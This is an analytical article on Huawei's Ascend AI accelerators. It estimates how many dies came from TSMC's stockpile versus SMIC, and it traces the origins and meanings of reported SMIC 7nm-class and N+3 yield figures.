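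A cross-section can show who made the die in any one accelerator, because the transistor gates on SMIC's N+2 are further apart than those on TSMC's 7nm process. Huawei therefore could not have given both manufacturers an identical layout. On 25 August 2025 TechInsights announced that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C, but it did not name a manufacturer. On 3 October it emerged that TechInsights had examined several samples and concluded that TSMC made their dies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TechInsights also found components from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, and an older generation of HBM.

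This refutes the claim that the 910C has nothing to do with TSMC, but it does not show that SMIC made none of the dies. If SMIC had supplied half of all 910Cs, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that three accelerators picked at random all contained TSMC dies. TechInsights probably could not pick at random, and accelerators bought together may well come from the same production batch, in which case several samples are hardly more informative than one. Finding an SMIC-made Ascend die in a teardown would prove that SMIC had supplied some, but it would be equally weak evidence of SMIC's share.

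### Could the stockpile account for all the accelerators?

Huawei's shipments and the number of dies in each chip give a better idea of how much SMIC must have contributed. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B needs one logic die and a 910C needs two. CSIS's industry sources put the 910C's packaging yield at about 75%.

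The calculation below assumes that all accelerators shipped in 2024, and the 152,000 shipped in 2025 that were not 910Cs, were 910Bs. It applies the 75% packaging yield to both the 910B and the 910C.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B accelerators | 507,000 | 152,000 | 659,000 |
| 910C accelerators | 0 | 653,000 | 653,000 |
| Dies in finished accelerators | 507,000 | 1,458,000 | 1,965,000 |
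| Dies needed, including packaging losses | 676,000 | 1,944,000 | 2,620,000 |

Huawei therefore needed about 2.6 million dies over the two years, and TSMC had supplied more than 2.9 million. That stockpile could have met the whole need, with about 280,000 dies left over, even if SMIC had delivered no usable dies.

That margin is only a tenth of the stockpile, so the result depends on the assumptions. The next table shows the result when each assumption is changed separately. Its last column gives the minimum number of dies SMIC must have supplied to make up the difference.

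| Assumption | Dies needed | TSMC dies available | Minimum from SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.62 million | 2.9 million | None |
| 910Bs have a packaging yield of 90% | 2.47 million | 2.9 million | None |
| Half of the 2024 accelerators were 910Cs | 2.96 million | 2.9 million | 0.06 million |
| Packaging yield is 60% for both models | 3.28 million | 2.9 million | 0.38 million |
| TSMC made only 2 million dies | 2.62 million | 2 million | 0.62 million |
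| Only 55% of the 2.9 million dies worked | 2.62 million | 1.6 million | 1.02 million |

The 90% packaging yield for the 910B is a reasonable guess, because CSIS's 75% refers only to the 910C and the 910B, with only one logic die, has fewer ways to fail in packaging. The mix of models in 2024 makes little difference. Patel and colleagues say only that most were 910Bs, but even if nearly half were 910Cs, the stockpile would almost have been enough.

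The biggest uncertainty is whether the published counts include defective dies. If they do, SMIC must have supplied around a million dies. That seems unlikely, because CSIS treats its 2 million dies as enough for a million 910Cs before packaging losses, which makes sense only if the dies worked. But nobody outside the companies can rule it out. Any dies that Huawei used in 2023, damaged, or set aside would also reduce the supply.

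### Why the shipments reveal so little about SMIC

Ignoring the stockpile of TSMC-made dies can make an estimate of SMIC's yield much too high. Suppose, purely for illustration, that SMIC spent 5,000 wafers a month on Ascend dies in 2025. At 80 dies per wafer, that is 4.8 million dies, good and bad. If SMIC made all of the 1.94 million good dies Huawei needed that year, its die yield was about 40%. If half of the good dies came from TSMC, SMIC's yield was 20%. If all of them did, the shipments can't be used to estimate SMIC's yield.

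Patel and colleagues say their shipment totals include dies from both TSMC and SMIC, but that production would have been much lower without the stockpile. They think SMIC's 7nm yields were poor and that it devoted a fairly small part of its capacity to Ascend because the smaller phone processors made better business sense. They still expected SMIC to produce 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, many of which Huawei would be unable to finish for lack of HBM.

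Read literally, that forecast means nearly 2.5 million SMIC dies in one year. McGuire attributes a lower figure for 2025, up to 1.5 million dies, to SemiAnalysis. Even 1.5 million, added to the 2.9 million from TSMC, would have given Huawei 4.4 million dies for accelerators that needed only 2.6 million. Huawei would have stored the rest until it had the memory to use them.

So with the same shipments, SMIC may have made hardly any usable Ascend dies, with TSMC's covering the shortfall, or well over a million that had not yet gone into accelerators. High sales therefore do not show whether SMIC's yield was good or bad, and low sales would not have either.

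### The suggestion that SMIC made few or none

McGuire leans towards the first picture. Huawei's roadmap gives the 950PR and 950DT a lower total processing performance, a measure of computing power used in American export controls, than the older 910C. Chip companies rarely announce a successor that is slower than the product it replaces. McGuire suggests that Huawei may be struggling to make advanced AI chips in China, and that TSMC rather than SMIC may have made the vast majority, or even all, of the 910B and 910C dies.

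The size of the dies explains much of the drop in performance. A 910C contains about 1,330 square millimetres of logic silicon and a 950 about 800. Because N+3 is denser, the 950 can fit roughly as much circuitry as 975 square millimetres would on N+2, but that is still about a quarter less than the 910C. Huawei probably accepted less circuitry to improve yield, which supports the first part of McGuire's argument.

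It is weaker support for the second part. The 950 is a new design on a new process, so Huawei could have had trouble with large dies on N+3 even if SMIC had made a reasonable number of 910-series dies on N+2. The idea that SMIC made none also conflicts with the account of CSIS's sources, who gave a yield for SMIC-made 910B dies, because a yield can only be measured on processed wafers. SMIC may still have made only a few, since a factory can establish its yield from a modest number of wafers.

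McGuire says only that the roadmap could indicate this explanation, and elsewhere describes the split between SMIC and TSMC in 2025 as uncertain. His caution seems right, because the teardowns and the arithmetic are both consistent with SMIC's share being close to zero, but neither proves it.

### When the stockpile was due to run out

TSMC's deliveries ended in late 2024, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out within nine months, by about June 2026. That would be consistent with SMIC having supplied no dies. The 280,000 dies left at the end of 2025 would have lasted less than two months at that year's rate of use, or about four months at the slower rate that Patel and colleagues expected for 2026. They thought a shortage of HBM would limit Huawei to at most 300,000 910Cs that year.

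The date is harder to reconcile with their own forecast for SMIC. If SMIC made 1.5 million or more dies in 2025 and memory was the scarce component, Huawei would have had far more logic dies than it could use, and the TSMC-made ones need not have run out so soon. Huawei may have chosen to use TSMC's dies first, perhaps because they performed better, but this is speculation.

Output from 2026 onwards should be more informative. Every Ascend 950 needs dies made on N+3, a process only SMIC operates, so TSMC's old dies cannot inflate the count. Further 910C production would also be informative. In McGuire's middle scenario, Huawei makes 500,000 of them in 2026, which would take another 1.33 million dies at a packaging yield of 75%. That would bring Huawei's total requirement since the start of 2024 to 3.95 million dies, about a million more than TSMC is thought to have made. If Huawei did produce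 that many 910Cs, SMIC must have supplied the difference, regardless of which dies went into which year's accelerators.

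## Reported yields of Ascend dies on SMIC's 7nm-class process

Many articles give a yield for Huawei's Ascend 910B or 910C, but nearly all repeat one of seven original sources: four news reports, two brokers' notes and the CSIS paper. These sources were published in 2024 and 2025 and give yields of 10% to 50% for Ascend chips. Most of the figures are for the 910B die, which SMIC makes on its N+2 process. Each 910C uses two of these dies.

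### The leaks of 2024

The earliest figure comes from *Major Chinese Players like Baidu Flock to Domestic Chips*, a January 2024 article in the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily. An unnamed industry source told the paper that the 910B's yield was "likely" 10–20%, which sounds more like an outsider's guess than a measurement.

In June two news reports described trouble with the 910B. The Information published the first on 25 June, according to Asia Times. According to Quartz's summary, The Information's sources said that SMIC was using machines designed for older generations of chips and that the new work was breaking some of their components. On 27 June another South Korean newspaper, ChosunBiz, reported a yield of about 20% after more than half a year of mass production.

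A day later, TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* (2024) repeated this in English, along with ChosunBiz's claim that equipment failures had kept SMIC from its target of 500,000 chips a year. Asia Financial's *Four of five Huawei AI chips defective as US sanctions bite* then attributed the 20% figure to TrendForce, which it described as a market research firm. TrendForce is one, but its news desk works separately from its researchers and had only summarised a newspaper report. A reader of all three articles could easily think that a newspaper and a research firm had independently arrived at 20%.

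The figure may also have changed meaning in translation. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* that, depending on the software, ChosunBiz's report translates as either four out of five chips "were defective" or four out of five "had defects". Tom's Hardware guessed that 20% of the dies were perfect and that Huawei could use many of the others at lower performance.

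Potkin reported in *Huawei aims to mass-produce newest AI chip in early 2025* (Reuters, November 2024) that one source with knowledge of the results put the 910C's yield at about 20%. Potkin's sources put the older 910B's yield at about 50% and said that even this yield had forced Huawei to cut its production targets and delay orders. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had ordered more than 100,000 910Bs that year but had received fewer than 30,000 by July.

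Two days before the Reuters report, Gao and Wu (2024) had also reported difficulties for Bloomberg in *China’s chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product*, writing that American restrictions were holding back Huawei's AI and phone chips. Later articles giving a 20% yield for the 910C add no evidence beyond Potkin's single source. For example, TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024) took the story from Taiwan's Commercial Times, which had taken it from Reuters.

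### The Financial Times and CSIS disagree

On 24 February 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people, that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to nearly 40% from 20% a year earlier. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the newspaper also reported that Huawei was aiming for 60%, in line with industry standards for similar chips, and that the Ascend line had become profitable for the first time. Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs in 2025, after 200,000 910Bs and no 910Cs in 2024.

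This leak also changed as it spread. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, applied the 40% yield to the 910C alone and misdated Reuters' November figures to September. The Manila Times (2025) carried the same text, including the wrong date. Zuhair made the strongest claim, in the title of *Huawei’s Ascend 910C Chip Reportedly Achieves Yield Rates Equal To NVIDIA’s H100*. However, Benzinga's *Huawei renforce la production de puces AI* gives an estimated yield of 60% for TSMC's production of the H100, citing a comparison by the analyst Austin Lyons.

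CSIS contradicted the Financial Times a few weeks later. A source told CSIS that of the roughly 80 Ascend 910B dies on an SMIC wafer, about 16 were fully functional, a yield of 20%. Other dies worked with reduced performance and some did not work at all, but the source did not know how many of each there were. CSIS also asked its industry sources about the 40% figure, and they said it was wrong and the yield was still 20%. For SMIC's much smaller phone processors, CSIS gives a yield of 50–70%.

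### The brokers' estimates

By May 2025, Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at the Japanese bank Mizuho, had written that SMIC's yields "remain fairly low, we estimate ~30%" (quoted in Saleem, *Mizuho*). He mentioned this in passing in a note about Nvidia, and did not explain the estimate or tie it to a particular chip. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) then presented it as the yield of the 910C.

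Morgan Stanley's figures became public when someone posted part of a research report on social media. Zafar reports in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* that the bank expected a yield of 30% for the 910B in 2025, rising to 70% by 2027, with SMIC processing 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips in 2025. The article gives the 30% in one place as the year-end level and in another as the figure for the whole year. It also puts SMIC's 2025 revenue from these chips at RMB58.5 million and the price of a single 910B at RMB50,000, which would mean sales of only 1,170 chips. The revenue figure is evidently far too low, so the article's other numbers need some caution too.

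Patel and colleagues described the yield in their September 2025 forecast as a conservative assumption. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, attributes a more specific scenario to their firm, SemiAnalysis. In it, SMIC devotes half its advanced capacity to Ascend and, with a yield below 50%, makes more than 5 million 910B dies in the last quarter of 2026. The scenario does not provide a measured yield, and its figures are inconsistent with the article's wafer forecast. Half of the 60,000 wafers a month that the article expects for 2026 would hold about 7.2 million dies a quarter, so making 5 million good ones would require a yield of about 70%.

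The table lists the traceable figures.

| Date | Yield | Product | Origin | Basis | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 10–20% | 910B | Asia Business Daily | One industry insider's estimate | Not stated |
| June 2024 | About 20% | 910B | ChosunBiz, via TrendForce | Newspaper report citing industry sources | Either usable dies or dies without defects |
| November 2024 | About 20% | 910C | Reuters (Potkin) | One source with knowledge of the results | "Fully functional" chips |
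| November 2024 | About 50% | 910B | Reuters (Potkin) | Unnamed sources | "Fully functional" chips |
| February 2025 | Nearly 40%, up from 20% | Huawei's "latest AI chips" | Financial Times, via TrendForce | Two unnamed people | Not stated |
| March 2025 | About 20% | 910B die | CSIS | One source; other industry sources agreed | Dies with no defect that lowers performance |
| March 2025 | 50–70% | Phone processors | CSIS | Not stated | Not stated |
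| By May 2025 | About 30% | None named | Mizuho, via Saleem | Analyst's estimate, no method given | Not stated |
| 2025 | 30%, with a forecast of 70% by 2027 | 910B | Morgan Stanley, via Zafar | Broker's forecast | Usable chips, by Zafar's definition |

### What the percentages may be counting

Reported yields for the Ascend 910B went from 20% in June 2024 to 50% in November and back to 20% the following March. SMIC is unlikely to have more than doubled its yield in five months and then lost the whole gain in four. Some of these figures may be wrong, and the sources were likely counting different things.

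The most important difference between sources is whether they count only perfect dies or also those that work with a faulty part switched off. If defects land at random and 20% of dies have none, the Poisson distribution implies that another 32% have exactly one. If Huawei could use six in ten of those by switching off the affected core, 39% of all dies would be usable. CSIS's 20% and the Financial Times' 40% could therefore describe the same wafers, and CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies with degraded performance.

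Sources disagree on whether Huawei uses many imperfect dies. CSIS says there is little demand for degraded Ascend chips, unlike for Nvidia's, while Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei ships most 910Bs and 910Cs with some compute elements disabled. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found at least four models of the 910B. It also found that the 910B has fewer active cores than the original 910, probably because of poor yields or limited capacity.

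CSIS and Tom's Hardware could both be right if Huawei set the 910B's official core count below the number of cores physically on the die. A die with one dead core would then meet the full specification, and a source could accurately call it fully functional. Even the 20% would then include some dies with defects.

Figures for the 910C may also include packaging losses. If the 40% figure includes them, the 75% packaging yield given by CSIS would put SMIC's die yield at about 53%. If 40% was the die yield, the same packaging yield would mean that 30% of the dies on SMIC's wafers ended up in working 910Cs.

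This ambiguity might explain why Reuters' figure for the 910C was so much lower than its figure for the 910B, although the two accelerators use essentially the same die. If two untested dies each have a 50% chance of working, and the pair has a 75% chance of surviving packaging, the yield is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 19%, which is close to Reuters' figure for the 910C. This calculation is wrong because packagers discard bad dies before pairing the rest. Somebody may still have used it for a briefing, or the match may be a coincidence.

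A simpler explanation is that the 910C was new. By November 2024, Huawei had sent out samples and planned mass production for the first quarter of 2025, so the 20% yield probably came from early batches. SMIC had by then been making the 910B in volume for about a year.

Yield figures for the same chip can also differ depending on the period they cover. A manager may quote the best month, the latest month or the average for the year. If SMIC's yield rose steadily from 20% to 40% over twelve months, the average was 30%, and a source could defend any of the three numbers. Die yield also usually excludes wafers scrapped whole, which may be a significant loss in a factory with frequent equipment failures.

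Mizuho's figure is also ambiguous because it refers to SMIC rather than to an Ascend chip. SMIC also makes phone processors on N+2, and these much smaller dies yield far better. If Rakesh meant an average for everything SMIC makes on the process, Ascend dies would yield well below 30%.

### Who supplied the figures

Huawei benefits when customers believe supply is about to improve. The Financial Times published its report a week after Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, gave Xi Jinping his upbeat account of domestic chipmaking. The leak may have been part of an effort to spread optimism, but Ren and the newspaper's sources may equally have been describing the same real improvement.

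Huawei can also have reasons to understate its progress. Reports of progress invite tighter American controls, and a supplier that is late with its orders may prefer to blame those controls rather than its own priorities. One of Potkin's sources said that Huawei would serve strategic government and corporate customers first because it had no short-term solution to the lack of EUV machines. The shortfall in ByteDance's deliveries is firmer evidence than the source's explanation for it, but a shortage of wafers or memory could have caused it, as could a low yield.

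ChosunBiz and Asia Business Daily are South Korean outlets, and Samsung, the country's largest company, competes with SMIC in contract chipmaking. South Korean insiders may dwell on a Chinese rival's difficulties, though they may also hear a lot from equipment suppliers. CSIS does not identify the industry sources who rejected the 40% figure. If they worked for SMIC's suppliers, they had good access but also a financial stake in how Washington judged its export controls.

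The CSIS paper argues that a 20% yield is less bad than it seems for such a large die, and predicts that the yield will probably improve significantly as SMIC gets more equipment and makes more wafers. CSIS supports strong export controls, and a low yield suggests that the controls are working, but the paper makes little use of the figure as evidence for this.

Rakesh's aside about Huawei supported a favourable view of Nvidia, whose shareholders have reason to welcome a struggling competitor. That alone does not justify dismissing the estimate.

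The larger problem is that brokers need a yield figure for their models even when they have no source for one. Mizuho's and Morgan Stanley's 30% is halfway between CSIS's 20% and the Financial Times' 40%. Averaging those two figures would have been reasonable, but the result would not be independent evidence.

### Did the yield really reach 40%?

Besides the denial by CSIS's sources, sceptics can point to the timing of an equipment sale to SMIC. CSIS reports that a shortage of inspection and measuring tools was holding down SMIC's yield. Huawei arranged for SMIC to get equipment from other Chinese factories. The parties negotiated the sale in the last quarter of 2024 and completed it in the first quarter of 2025, when some of the machines may still have been awaiting installation, so the new tools could hardly have doubled the yield by February.

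A 40% yield of perfect dies would also have put SMIC close to TSMC's early results. When Nvidia moved its GPUs to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020, about 41.5% of the dies were free of defects, according to CSIS. Nvidia's die was somewhat larger, so SMIC would still have been slightly behind.

The Financial Times' sources may also have seen only part of Huawei's business. They gave a figure of 200,000 accelerators for 2024, while Patel and colleagues think Huawei shipped 507,000. The difference doesn't make the sources less credible if they were counting only accelerators with SMIC-made dies. But if they meant all of Huawei's production, their volume figure was probably far too low, which makes their yield figure less credible.

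There are still good reasons to believe these figures. Yields normally rise as a factory gains experience, and by February 2025 SMIC had been making the 910B in volume for more than a year. The starting yield of 20% matches what ChosunBiz reported in 2024. The 40% figure is lower than the 50% that Reuters' sources gave for the 910B three months earlier.

Most plausibly, the 40% figure was roughly right as the share of usable dies. Nvidia sells every H100 with some cores switched off, so an estimate of 60% for TSMC's H100 production presumably measures usable dies. If Huawei set its 60% goal to match such chips, its own 40% probably measured usable dies too.

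If the newspaper's sources counted usable dies in both years, the rise from 20% to 40% corresponds, under the assumptions used earlier, to a rise from about 8% to 20% in perfect dies. CSIS's sources would then have been right about the yield in early 2025, but SMIC would have made a lot of progress to reach it, and that progress fits poorly with CSIS's account.

### Figures published in 2026

Articles from 2026 mostly repeat older figures. In September, Hart (2026) still gave a yield of 20–40% for the 910C in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, which matches the leaks of 2024 and 2025. Hart contrasts this with more than 90% at leading foundries, but the comparison exaggerates SMIC's disadvantage because yields that high are typical of small dies. For TSMC's 7nm process, CSIS gives more than 90% for Apple's A12 phone processor but the 41.5% mentioned above for Nvidia's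 GPU.

Hart reports one new forecast, made by Goldman Sachs in August 2026, that SMIC's yield would reach 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2035. The bank released a report on 24 August about China's efforts to make its own chips, according to Eastmoney's *高盛上调预测：2030年中国芯片业资本开支将达820亿美元* (2026). Caixin's *高盛：未来10年中国先进制程芯片供需缺口缩至34%* (2026) covered the bank's prediction that China's shortage of advanced chips would narrow to 34% over ten years.

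Hart does not specify which process or die size Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 50% yield in 2030 covers. If it refers to the 910B die, Goldman Sachs is far more pessimistic than Morgan Stanley, which expected 70% by 2027. The forecast may instead be an average that includes denser processes, with which SMIC has less experience. It implies that Goldman Sachs thinks the present yield is below 50%, but it is not a measurement of the 2026 yield.

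### The range the evidence supports

For the first half of 2025, the evidence supports a yield of 20% to 40% for the 910B die on N+2. About 20% is the best figure for dies without harmful defects, because CSIS's source specified what the figure measured. A yield near 40% is plausible if it includes all the dies Huawei could use, even those with some cores switched off. Reuters' 50% is the only estimate above this range, and it is hard to reconcile with earlier and later reports.

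The yield in 2024 was probably lower, with 10–20% of dies free of harmful defects. SMIC has probably improved on the 2025 figures, with more equipment and another year and a half of practice, but the traceable estimates of N+2's actual yield stop in 2025.

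## Yield claims for N+3, SMIC's densest process

Unlike N+2, N+3, which SMIC introduced in late 2025, has no public yield figure from a person reported to know the production results. The public claims range from under 30% to 70%. Most are for "SMIC 5nm", a name that appears on no official SMIC roadmap, and nearly all date from before anyone could buy a chip made on N+3.

### "Less than one-third of TSMC's"

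The most repeated claim comes from a Financial Times report of 6 February 2024 that SMIC would make 5nm Kirin phone processors for Huawei as early as that year. According to Today in the Markets, a site that reproduced part of the text, the newspaper wrote that SMIC's yield was "less than one-third of TSMC's". The newspaper defined yield as the number of chips good enough to ship, even if imperfect. It did not specify which process the figure applied to, and the preceding paragraph discussed SMIC's prices for both 5nm and 7nm products.

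Other outlets filled in the missing process name. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* and Asia Times both took the figure to be a 7nm yield. Sohail, in *SMIC's 5nm Chip Prices Could Be Up To 50 Percent More Expensive*, gave one-third as the 5nm yield and cited TrendForce. The figure is much more likely to be for 7nm, because SMIC had no 5nm production to measure in February 2024. Mora, in *China Is Close to Manufacturing 5 nm Chips*, writes that SMIC missed its target of having 5nm ready for mass production by the end of 2024.

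The ratio is also hard to convert into a percentage without knowing TSMC's yield on a comparable die. SMIC's yield was below 30% if TSMC's was 90%, but below 20% if TSMC's was 60%. The sources were anonymous, and *Huawei reportedly set to produce 5nm smartphone chips* (2024), a trade article published the same day, raised the suspicion that they had an interest in how Chinese chipmaking was portrayed.

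The same ratio appeared again in South Korea about a year later. Park Yoo-ak, an analyst at the broker Kiwoom Securities, expected SMIC's 5nm yield to be less than a third of TSMC's, according to a translated Korean report on the industry forum SemiWiki. The report put TSMC's yield at over 90%, which implies roughly 30% or less for SMIC. Wccftech got Kiwoom's data from a tipster who posts as @Jukanlosreve, and TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) relied on Wccftech. Lee and Li's *SiCarrier bets on DUV for 5nm chips as SMIC's yield stalls*, in DIGITIMES, put the one-third ratio in its headline as a description of SMIC's current performance, although Kiwoom's figure was a forecast.

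Park may have reused the Financial Times' figures. The newspaper put SMIC's yield at under a third of TSMC's and its prices 40–50% higher, and Park put the yield at under a third and the price 50% higher. If so, the Korean and Taiwanese reports add no evidence. The sources behind TrendForce's summary also wrongly expected Huawei to make the Ascend 910C on SMIC's 5nm process, when the chip uses 7nm-class dies.

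In February 2024, chip engineers told Asia Times that SMIC might manage yields of 50% at 7nm and 30–40% at 5nm. This was a forecast, and it is unclear what die size they had in mind. But their 7nm figure matches the low end of the 50–70% range that CSIS later gave for SMIC's phone processors, so their 5nm figure is a reasonable starting point for small dies on a new process.

### The rumour of 60–70%

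In 2025, before any phone with an N+3 processor was on sale, Fixed Focus Digital, a tipster on the Chinese social network Weibo, claimed that SMIC's 5nm yield had reached 60–70%. The tipster compared this with Samsung's 3nm yield, according to Sohail in *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*. The tipster gave no die size, and Sohail reports no source for the claim.

@Jukanlosreve replied that an undisclosed source in China considered the figure invented. Both the figure and the denial are anonymous claims, and @Jukanlosreve had earlier helped spread Kiwoom's much lower estimate. Sohail made the better objection that if SMIC could make 5nm chips at a commercially viable yield, Huawei should have been selling some, but Huawei's newest notebook processor was still a 7nm chip.

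That objection weakened somewhat in November 2025, when Huawei launched a phone with an N+3 processor. SMIC must have been running N+3 wafers for months by then, so somebody could have known an early yield in mid-2025. The rumoured yield is not absurd either, since TSMC's original 7nm process, also made without EUV, would have yielded about 88% for a die of this size. But there is still no positive reason to believe the rumour.

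It is also unclear what people meant by "5nm" at that time. In the June 2025 TechInsights newsletter *Huawei announces 5nm*, Hutcheson (2025) treated Huawei as having reached 5nm about a quarter earlier than he had predicted in 2023, but questioned how equivalent it was to Western 5nm. Six months later, TechInsights found in a teardown that N+3 was well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. Of the SMIC processes found in products, only N+3 could fit the claims, but some of the claims may have been about a denser process that never reached production.

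In its report, Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for the Kirin 9020, which SMIC makes on N+2, to show how poorly a larger die would yield. Readers could also mistake this figure for a measurement, but Epoch AI offers no evidence for it.

### TechInsights' judgement

TechInsights has taken N+3 apart, and its analysts are pessimistic. This first showed in Rajesh Krishnamurthy's warning about the tight metal pitch, which Tom's Hardware quoted in December 2025. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* also points to SMIC's equipment, since the ASML scanner approved for sale to China aligns patterns to within 1.6 nm, compared with less than 1 nm for ASML's latest DUV model. The article adds that observers consider N+3 expensive and probably dependent on subsidies.

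In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026), TechInsights accepts that SMIC can make a production-quality phone chip on N+3, but argues that the process will not be viable for data-centre AI chips. It cites the limits of DUV, the newness of the process and the much larger dies that such chips need.

This is informed opinion about the direction of the yield problem, but it gives no yield figure. Intel's and TSMC's experience shows that yields can differ widely at similar densities. Ahmad and Wagner, who also measured N+3, conclude that it does not match TSMC's N6 in maturity or cost, but the public part of their report gives no yield figure either.

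| Date | Claim | Process named | Origin | Weight as evidence on N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Under a third of TSMC's yield | None | Financial Times | Very little, since it probably describes N+2 |
| February 2024 | 30–40% | 5nm | Engineers, via Asia Times | Some, as an early forecast |
| March 2025 | Under a third of TSMC's, or roughly 30% at most | 5nm | Kiwoom Securities, via SemiWiki | Little, and possibly copied from the Financial Times |
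| 2025 | 60–70% | 5nm | Weibo tipster, via Sohail | Very little |
| December 2025 | "Significant yield challenges", no number | N+3 | Tom's Hardware, quoting TechInsights | Good on the difficulty, silent on the size |
| 2026 | 70% | N+2, through the Kirin 9020 | Epoch AI | None, since it is an assumption |

### What phone sales add

Huawei launched the Mate 80 line on 25 November 2025 with two processors, the Kirin 9030 and the 9030 Pro, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Launches New Mate 80 Series with Kirin 9030* (2025). Both are N+3 chips. On 13 October 2026, Huawei announced that it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*.

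Every one of those products contains a processor that works, so sales put a floor under the number of good dies. They do not put one under the yield. A wafer holds about 450 dies the size of the Kirin 9030, and the number of good ones is

good dies = wafers × 450 × die yield

Sales give only the left-hand side of the equation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Huawei needed 20 million N+3 phone processors in the first year. Huawei has not published the real number. The table shows how many wafers a month SMIC would have had to process at different yields.

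| Die yield | Wafers needed in the year | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 444,000 | 37,000 |
| 30% | 148,000 | 12,300 |
| 50% | 89,000 | 7,400 |
| 70% | 63,000 | 5,300 |
| 90% | 49,000 | 4,100 |

CSIS put SMIC's 7nm output at 20,000 wafers a month in early 2025. Given that figure, a yield of 10% looks impossible, but 30% and 90% would both fit. An outsider would need to know how many N+3 wafers SMIC runs for phones to tell which is closer, and that number is also secret.

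Repeating the calculation with the real total of 100 million is not much more useful. Huawei resumed Kirin production in August 2023, 38 months before the announcement. At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would have processed 760,000 wafers by then. Some earlier Kirin dies were smaller, so 500 per wafer is a fair average, which gives 380 million dies. The average yield was therefore at least 26% if all of them were Kirins, or at least 53% if only half were. Most of these dies must have come from N+2, which was SMIC's only process for new Kirins until the Mate 80. Huawei's total also covers products other than phones, with no breakdown.

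Sales also include dies with defects that Huawei can work around. The plain Kirin 9030 has three medium-sized processor cores and the Pro has four, according to Notebookcheck's *HiSilicon Kirin 9030*. Huawei could therefore sell a Pro die with one broken medium-sized core as a plain 9030. But it may also be switching off working cores to create a cheaper model, as other chip companies do, so the two versions don't prove that the defect rate is high.

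### The stacked Kirin 9050

Huawei's next phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, has 55% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor "at the same process node", according to *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026). This suggests that it again uses N+3. Huawei gets the extra density from LogicFolding, its name for splitting a circuit across two layers of silicon and bonding one on top of the other.

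Stacking can greatly reduce yield. If a manufacturer bonds two whole wafers before cutting them into dies, it cannot discard the bad dies first, and a stack works only if both of its dies do. Epoch AI calculates that at a die yield of 70%, about half of such stacks would work, not counting bonding failures. At 30%, only 9% would. Huawei probably bonds whole wafers, since Epoch AI identifies wafer-to-wafer bonders as the tools LogicFolding depends on most.

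A company with a 30% yield would be unlikely to put such a design into its main phones. The Kirin 9050 is therefore mild evidence that small N+3 dies were yielding reasonably well by the summer of 2026. The evidence is mild because Huawei folds only the most critical parts of the chip, and if one layer carries little circuitry, many defects in it will do no harm. Huawei may also accept losses that a company with access to TSMC would not.

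Xu Songyu, who heads the Huawei department responsible for phone chips, told the October briefing that it was unclear at first whether high-yield mass production was possible. According to Yicai Global, Xu said the results at every stage then met or exceeded expectations. Favorable claims are to be expected at a product briefing, and Xu gave no percentage. No yield figure for the Kirin 9050 seems to have been published elsewhere.

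A reasonable guess for N+3 yields on phone-sized dies in late 2026 is roughly 40–70%. If CSIS is right, SMIC's phone processors on N+2 were yielding 50–70% in early 2025. N+3 is harder to make, but SMIC has had a year of volume production to improve it.

### Is the Ascend 950 made on N+3?

The yield of N+3 matters for AI only if Huawei uses the process for Ascend accelerators. Epoch AI writes that SMIC makes the compute dies of the Ascend 950 and 960 on N+3, and that the 970 will "likely" move to N+4. It does not hedge the claim about the 950 and 960, but it cites no teardown for it. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that Huawei did not say which foundry would make the 950 when it announced the chip.

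The evidence that Huawei's Ascend 950PR is made on N+3 is mostly circumstantial. N+3 is the densest process SMIC has in mass production, and it was in volume use for phones a few months before Huawei began mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026. Huawei also added hardware for low-precision arithmetic and for a programming style closer to Nvidia's while using much less silicon than in the 910C, which is easier on a denser process. But the 950 also has less total processing performance than the 910C, so Huawei could conceivably have made it on N+2.

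N+2 would have had advantages, since SMIC has years more practice with it and its wires do not need quadruple patterning. The main reason to take the possibility of N+2 seriously is TechInsights' verdict that N+3 is not viable for data-centre chips. Ahmad and Wagner were also noncommittal in June 2026, when the 950PR had been in production for months, discussing what would follow "if" the lessons of N+3 reached Ascend accelerators.

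Still, TechInsights and Epoch AI may disagree less than it seems. The 950's smaller dies make a low-yielding process more workable. Huawei could also use a process that is a poor commercial choice, especially while memory rather than logic limits its output.

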